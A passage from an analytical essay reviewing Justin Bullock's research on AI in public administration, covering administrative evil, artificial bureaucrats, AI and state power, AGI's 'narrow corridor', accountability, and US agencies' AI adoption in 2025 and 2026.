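Two such different cases can show that AI doesn't have a uniform effect on discretion, but they are much weaker evidence for the shape of the relationship. A straight line fits any two points, so comparing one auditing case with one policing case can't by itself show that the relationship changes direction. That claim has to draw on theory and on differences within each case. Auditing and policing also differ in their data, their legal powers and the danger to the people involved, any of which could explain the contrast as well as bureaucratic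 form does. Studying several police forces with different degrees of automation would help to separate these causes.

### Five routes to administrative evil

Guy Adams and Danny Balfour developed the idea of administrative evil in connection with the Holocaust. *Administrative Evil* (2023) explains that administration helped make the genocide possible, although much of the evil was masked at the time. Officials who processed papers or arranged transport could regard their work as ordinary.

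Young, Johannes Himmelreich, Bullock and Kyoung-Cheol Kim applied this idea to AI in 2021. Their article, which won PMRA's Camilla Stivers Award the next year, offers an ethical framework for researchers and for managers deciding whether to adopt AI. It describes five ways AI can make administrative evil more likely. A welfare office that buys fraud-detection software can illustrate all five.

- **Quantification bias** gives too much weight to whatever the office can count. Its reports record the money recovered but not the families who went without food after a false accusation.
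- **Organisational value misalignment** means that the system's goals differ from the agency's. The office exists to support poor families, while the software pursues repayments.
- **Technical inscrutability** prevents staff from seeing how the system reaches its results. A caseworker who can't find out why it flagged a family can't notice that the reason is absurd.
- **AI exuberance** is enthusiasm that runs ahead of the evidence. Managers buy the software to look modern, then trust it more than its record warrants.
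- **Control centralisation** puts decisions in very few hands. Someone at headquarters lowers the threshold for an accusation, and no local official can soften the result.

These routes can reinforce one another. The programmer improves a score, the manager meets a target and the caseworker sends the letter the system produced. Nobody has to intend harm, and the person who might have felt uneasy about it never meets the family. Bullock and Young similarly argue that psychological distance can allow an official to use power oppressively in ways they would find too difficult in person.

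The framework identifies dangers but doesn't estimate how often they lead to serious harm. Local discretion doesn't always protect people. The Boston housing clerks whom Lipsky described used their discretion to undermine racial integration, and tighter central control might have stopped them. The argument against centralisation is strongest when the people in control are the danger, or when nobody outside can correct their mistakes.

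### From tasks to whole jobs

The 2019 and 2020 scheme assigns tasks one at a time. In October 2020 Bullock and Kim presented a conference paper on "artificial bureaucrats", AI agents that fill a whole role in an agency. They considered how such agents might work alongside people, given that people and machines think, decide and act differently.

This change makes the earlier scheme harder to apply, because one job can include tasks that need different degrees of discretion. A clerk who issues café permits may also calm an angry neighbour or notice that one landlord is behind a dozen applications. An artificial bureaucrat would have to either do the tasks that the scheme leaves to people or identify those tasks and pass them on.

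In 2022, Bullock, Kim and Hsini Huang drew on the German sociologist Max Weber to think about whole organisations. Weber's "ideal type" of bureaucracy is a pure model for comparison with real offices, not a recommendation. Its offices have precisely defined powers, stand in a hierarchy with set channels of communication, and keep formal records. Its officials have special training, devote themselves fully to the work, and follow comprehensive rules that a person can learn.

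AI seems to suit parts of this model very well. Weber thought modern administration had to work faster, stay objective, act predictably and apply increasingly complex law. Software can work quickly and has no personal feelings about an applicant. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) suggests that AI should ideally keep encoding administrative processes in formal logic, as earlier digital systems did, which can make an organisation more transparent.

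That description fits the Dutch student grants program better than it fits a system that learns from data. A system that learns from data raises Bell's problem of decisions that nobody can explain. It could be as predictable as Weber demanded while weakening the rules and records that let others check the work.

The other half of the analysis comes from Simon, who saw organisations as arrangements for making decisions and moving information, with weak points caused by people's bounded rationality. AI could strengthen some of these points. But if an agency divides its work partly because no official can handle all of it, a machine with different limits could remove that reason for dividing it.

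Bullock, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *The Challenge of AI Governance for Public Organizations*, draw on Weber and Simon to identify the resulting problems: human officials have a smaller range of tasks, managers lose control, and the structure of the bureaucracy changes. The broader dangers are dehumanisation and the loss of human control.

The first two problems may be connected. Young, Bullock and Lecy had already warned that automation could distance staff from work that helps them learn. A permit supervisor who began as a clerk has seen hundreds of applications and knows what a suspicious one looks like. If software takes over the routine files, her successor may have to supervise it without having done the work.

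## General AI and the work at Convergence Analysis, 2023 to 2026

An AI agent that could do the permit clerk's whole job would raise questions her city can't settle alone, such as which company supplies the agent and who else can control it. Bullock had moved towards broader questions like these as lead editor of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* (2024), which covers military AI and US-China relations as well as public agencies.

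He also became a senior researcher at Convergence Analysis, according to Humanist Perspectives' *Dr. Justin B. Bullock*. Convergence studies AI strategy to reduce existential risk, and has published work on scenario planning and reviews of AI regulation. Bullock's name is on two 2023 posts in LessWrong's *Convergence Analysis (org)*. One is an experimental short story about a future AI model, and the other discusses whether developers should open-source AI.

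Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, now lists Bullock as vice president of policy on its *Team* page. The reports on its *Research* page, which runs to August 2026, are credited to his colleagues, so the fullest statements of his own views on AI and the state remain two papers from 2024 and 2025.

### Three kinds of power

In *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, Srivastava and Bullock (2024) ask what governments and companies gain from AI. They adapt the political theorist Steven Lukes's account of power. Instrumental power acts on other people directly. Structural power comes from holding a position that others depend on or can't easily escape. Discursive power shapes what people want and what they regard as normal.

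| | Governments | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| **Instrumental** | Autonomous weapons, detecting fraudulent Medicare claims | Close monitoring of employees |
| **Structural** | Surveillance that makes a population easier to govern | Control of the computing power that the best models need |
| **Discursive** | Propaganda tailored to each reader | Doorbell cameras that make watching the neighbours seem normal |

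Some of these uses already existed in 2024, and others were forecasts. The scheme helps identify kinds of power that are easy to miss, especially discursive power, but it doesn't measure how much power anyone gains.

The paper then discusses digital sovereignty, a state's claim to authority over digital technology. In one sense sovereignty is a legal status that only states have, so even a technology company richer than most countries can't join the United Nations or sign a peace treaty. States defend this status by seeking control over AI, for example by regulating its developers or restricting exports of chips.

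Sovereignty can also mean the daily work of governing, much of which states do with private partners. In this sense, AI makes a state more sovereign, even if a company built it. The European Union regulates American technology companies while working with them to build its "sovereign cloud". Srivastava and Bullock therefore expect states and technology companies to cooperate and compete at the same time, and they reject the prediction that the companies will replace states.

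This complicates the older account of discretion. The people who wrote the Dutch student grants software answered to a Dutch agency, but if a ministry rents a general-purpose model, engineers at a company, perhaps in another country, make some of the choices about how the model handles an ambiguous instruction.

Srivastava and Bullock also consider AI agents as decision-makers in their own right, and compare them to corporations and bureaucracies, whose goals never fully match those of the people inside them. They distinguish three degrees of autonomy. A person "in the loop" starts and controls the task, a person "on the loop" can only stop it, and a person "out of the loop" plays no active part. An agent with nobody in the loop might clear a backlog of asylum cases by deciding them itself.

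### The narrow corridor

Bullock and colleagues bring these concerns back to public administration in their 2025 paper on artificial general intelligence. They borrow the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. The corridor lies between the despotic state, which is strong enough to crush its citizens' freedom, and the absent state, which is too weak to keep order or protect rights. Free societies survive inside the corridor, where the state and society are each strong enough to check the other.

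The corridor is narrow because both sides keep trying to gain power, and new technology can give one of them an advantage. Industrialisation, for example, made mass protest more likely and more expensive to suppress. Democracies adapted with social insurance and formal collective bargaining.

AGI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction. A government could use AI to analyse every camera feed continuously, whereas today someone usually looks at the footage only after a crime. But citizens and criminals could use the same technology to build false identities or financial arrangements too complex for officials to follow. Digital money has already had both effects, since electronic payments made the economy easier for states to see while Bitcoin gave money launderers a new tool.

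The corridor image may be too simple, because a state can be despotic towards some people and absent for others, and averaging the two would make the country look well balanced. For example, a tax office might see every payment a waitress receives but lose track of a millionaire whose AI agents move his money through forty companies.

### Decisions, organisations and votes

The paper considers AGI at three levels of government. At the level of individual decisions, an agent could take over most of a policy analyst's job. It would assign one sub-agent to read the licensing rules, another to check the case law and a third to contact outside parties, then combine their findings. A human administrator would approve or reject the result. Many civil servants would move to supervising such agents, while people might keep work such as in-person welfare assessments and delicate diplomacy.

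Bullock and colleagues describe two possible designs for an organisation. One is a single vast system that copies itself whenever there is more work and shares information among the copies. This would extend system-level bureaucracy much further than the Dutch offices did. The other keeps Weber's separate offices and puts a trained AI agent in each. The second design seems easier to oversee because someone can inspect what passes between the offices, although that advantage shrinks if every office runs the same model.

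The highest level is democratic input, which sets the goals that agencies pursue. Researchers have begun testing whether language models can predict how individual citizens would vote. With enough information, a "digital twin" might represent someone on questions she has no time to study. Bullock and colleagues worry that the system might not do what citizens want, that the twin might be inaccurate, and that people who delegate their votes might give up a meaningful part of public life even if the twin were always right.

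### A new default

For narrow AI, the paper keeps the earlier rule that only simple tasks suit full automation. With AGI, the default would instead be to give most government tasks to an AI agent. Good government would almost require this, because the agent would match or beat an official on quality, cost and scale.

Much of this conclusion follows from the definition of AGI, and the paper uses two. Its introduction describes a system that equals or exceeds people at all decision-making tasks. It later adopts a weaker definition, a system that performs as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks. A system that met the first definition would justify the new default almost automatically. One that met only the second could still be poor at particular tasks, so an agency would have to keep testing it task by task, much as Bullock recommended in 2019.

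The paper also credits AGI with a comparative advantage in essentially every domain. This is impossible in the economic sense of the term, because comparative advantage depends on what each party would otherwise be doing, so nobody can have it in everything. The error matters in practice because, if computing power is scarce, an agency may do best to keep people on the tasks where AGI's lead is smallest, even if AGI leads in all of them.

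Still, AGI changes the framework substantially. Complexity is no longer a reason to prefer a person once a machine handles it better. Uncertainty also becomes a much weaker reason, because even in a case like the labour board's dispute, an AGI might weigh the available evidence more carefully than a person.

### Simple returns and rolling stops

Even before AGI, a task's simplicity was not a sufficient reason to automate it, as the Internal Revenue Service's automatic audits of low-paid workers show. A simple tax return is easy for software to process, but its simplicity is a poor guide to how much tax is at stake or how badly a mistaken audit would hurt the claimant.

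Bullock and colleagues think more capable AI would help. Suppose a mother's tax return and her child's school record give different addresses. Fixed rules might trigger an audit, but a more capable system could work out from context that the family moved in March. It could also analyze the complicated returns of wealthy people.

That seems right about what the software could do, but an agency still chooses whom to audit, and it could use better software to pursue poor claimants more thoroughly. Accurate software also doesn't guarantee action. The paper cites a field evaluation in which a model identified fraudulent firms and inspectors confirmed that the firms didn't exist, but the tax department responded late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for acting on the warnings.

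The Tesla recall over rolling stops concerns a law that works tolerably only because officers don't always enforce it. The recall went further than fines in one respect, because a driver who fears a ticket may still roll through an empty junction at night, and an officer can then decide whether to overlook it, but a car that always stops removes that decision.

As monitoring gets cheaper, the state can watch more of what people do and punish more of the minor violations it used to ignore. Legislators could respond by rewriting the rule to let cars roll slowly through an empty junction, but they would then have to specify what officers judged by eye, such as how slow is slow enough and how clear the view must be. A great many laws would need similar rewriting, and people would have to live under the literal wording of each one until legislators rewrote it.

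Leniency can also be unfair, since an officer may let one driver go and fine the next. Perfect enforcement is an improvement where the public wants the written rule applied to everybody, but it does the most damage where legislators wrote a strict rule because they expected officials to soften it.

### Reasons that outlast capability

Bullock and colleagues name transparency, accountability and responsiveness as the main concerns about AI in government. They expect responsiveness to improve as AI becomes more capable, since a system as competent as an official should adapt to new situations equally well. Interpretability research, which tries to trace a model's output to particular parts of its network, may improve transparency, but they consider this research immature.

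Accountability is harder. An organisation can answer for its AI agents much as it answers for its staff, but nobody can punish an AI as they would a person. A model shared by many agencies could also repeat one harmful decision across all of them faster than local overseers could react. These are good reasons to have a named official who can inspect the system and stop it, but weaker reasons to have a person decide every case, since ministers already answer for thousands of decisions they never see.

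Moral responsibility is a stronger reason for humans to decide particular cases. The public has expected officials to weigh moral considerations and take personal responsibility for the result. The paper cites the economists Anton Korinek and Megan Juelfs, who expect some "nostalgic" jobs to survive because people prefer a human decision. If this is only a preference, it may fade as people get used to machines. The case for human decisions would be more durable if a defendant facing prison is owed a judgment by someone who understands what prison is like, but the paper doesn't develop that argument.

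Bullock and colleagues expect three of the five routes to administrative evil to remain open with AGI: misaligned organisational goals, inscrutable systems and centralised control. They suggest that centralised control may matter most. It also looks like the strongest reason for concern, because AGI's controllers may want something terrible, and a more capable system that does exactly what they want would make the harm worse.

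Yet their list of possible benefits includes AI systems that reliably pass on the legislature's wishes to agencies, without the distortions that human staff introduce. The same reliability would serve a president who ignored the legislature. A government that depends on thousands of officials must expect some of them to refuse, delay or talk to a journalist. That independence is a reason to keep some officials who can refuse, though not every post, because officials can also abuse it, as Boston's housing clerks did.

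### AI as part of the office

In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson argue that current AI systems in government are too general and autonomous to be simply tools that one person uses for one purpose. They also deny that these systems are moral subjects. Bureaucracies hold people responsible by offering promotion and threatening dismissal or prison, which works because people have lasting aversions. An operator can delete an AI system's memory or switch off its response to incentives, so penalties cannot reliably influence it.

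They place AI instead in an agency's structure, alongside its procedures and chains of command. A rule book affects what officials do, and they may cite it to justify their decisions, but nobody holds it responsible. Treating an AI system as the responsible party creates what Schmitz and Bryson call an ethics sink, where responsibility disappears because people have assigned it to something that can't bear it.

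This complicates the idea of an artificial bureaucrat. If a refusal letter comes from "your caseworker" and the caseworker is software, a family may never learn which person to complain to. Bullock doesn't claim that an artificial bureaucrat deserves blame.

Schmitz and Bryson set three conditions for using AI in an agency. Lines of human accountability must be clear and just. People must be able to verify that the system works correctly. And the AI must not damage either of the agency's purposes, which are to carry out legislation faithfully and to provide long-term stability. The third condition covers dangers that assessing tasks individually would miss, such as a supplier going bankrupt or using the agency's dependence to blackmail it.

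The argument depends mostly on the second condition. Schmitz and Bryson argue that officials can check what a system produces without understanding its inner workings. If it marks where two documents disagree, a person can read both and see whether it is right. They think such checks will always be feasible as long as people can understand laws and policy results. That is too optimistic for some decisions. A caseworker can't verify by reading a file that a child will be safe at home next year, and an agency may need years of outcomes to find out whether the system's judgments were any good. During those years, the official who signs may become a "moral crumple zone", the scholar Madeleine Elish's term for a person who takes the blame for a system they couldn't control.

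### The remedies

Bullock and colleagues propose to keep free societies in the corridor with technical safeguards, mixed teams of people and AI, and stronger democratic oversight. One safeguard would let an agency learn a single fact, such as that an applicant's income is below the limit, without seeing the whole record. They also want governments to rehearse for AGI.

In March 2025 Bullock put this advice to policymakers in an article for Americans for Responsible Innovation. Bullock, in *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI*, compares democracies to a performer on a high wire, with authoritarianism on one side, anarchy on the other and AGI as a possible hurricane. He makes three recommendations:

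- Governments should require privacy protections and invest in AI whose decisions people can audit and understand.
- Critical decisions should involve a person or at least human review, and an official should formally approve high-stakes outcomes after the system has explained its recommendation.
- Governments from city councils to Congress should run exercises on how they would govern if advanced AI were everywhere.

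The second recommendation depends on a task's stakes, which the 2019 rule left out, and not on its difficulty. It is also in tension with the paper's new default, because an official who must approve the work of a faster and more capable agent has little basis for disagreeing with it and little time to do so. Her approval would protect people only if she had the expertise to question the agent and was not penalized for slowing it down.

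### Agencies in 2026

The 2025 paper found no agents in the American government's list of AI uses that completed varied and complex tasks on their own. Its evidence of what AI could do was test scores that newer models have long since passed. By September 2026 the Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the American armed forces, had nearly 200 agentic bots running autonomously, its chief information officer said in *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (Konkel, 2026). The phrase "digital employees" is close to Bullock's idea of artificial bureaucrats, though the number of bots doesn't measure how much judgment each one exercises.

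US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in 2025, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), which covers 56 agencies. About half had reached a pilot or full deployment, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), and common types included summarising text, finding patterns in data and running chatbots. Most of this is support work of the kind Bullock's framework has always allowed.

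The doubling probably overstates the change. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that it reflected better reporting, new uses and NASA's list, which grew by roughly 2,260 percent to 425 entries. NASA alone accounts for more than a fifth of the increase. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* finds that the scale and pace of adoption vary significantly between agencies.

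*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) describes agentic systems as still at an early stage. Its example is Estonia's Bürokratt, which began as a hand-coded chatbot. Developers are adding a language model that can search the country's public databases to answer complicated questions. They eventually want Bürokratt to coordinate the AI agents of different agencies. Estonians would then have a single point of contact with the state, and any error there would affect the whole country.

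American agencies are also using AI in rulemaking. Newhouse (2026) reports growing concern that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend as the Trump administration pursues deregulation (*AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*). Writing regulations is high-discretion work, and a regulation affects far more people than a ruling on one benefit claim.

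Funding may determine how much of the human oversight in Bullock's framework agencies keep. Four technology investments at the departments of State, Agriculture and Transportation are meant to speed up permits and bring AI into more of their systems. They are part of an $83 million round that includes agentic AI (Will, 2026, *New TMF investments*). Three weeks later, an Agriculture Department technology official called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Bullock's framework assumes that an agency takes people out of a decision because a machine can make it well. The official's reason was a shortage of people, which would apply to hard decisions as much as to easy ones.
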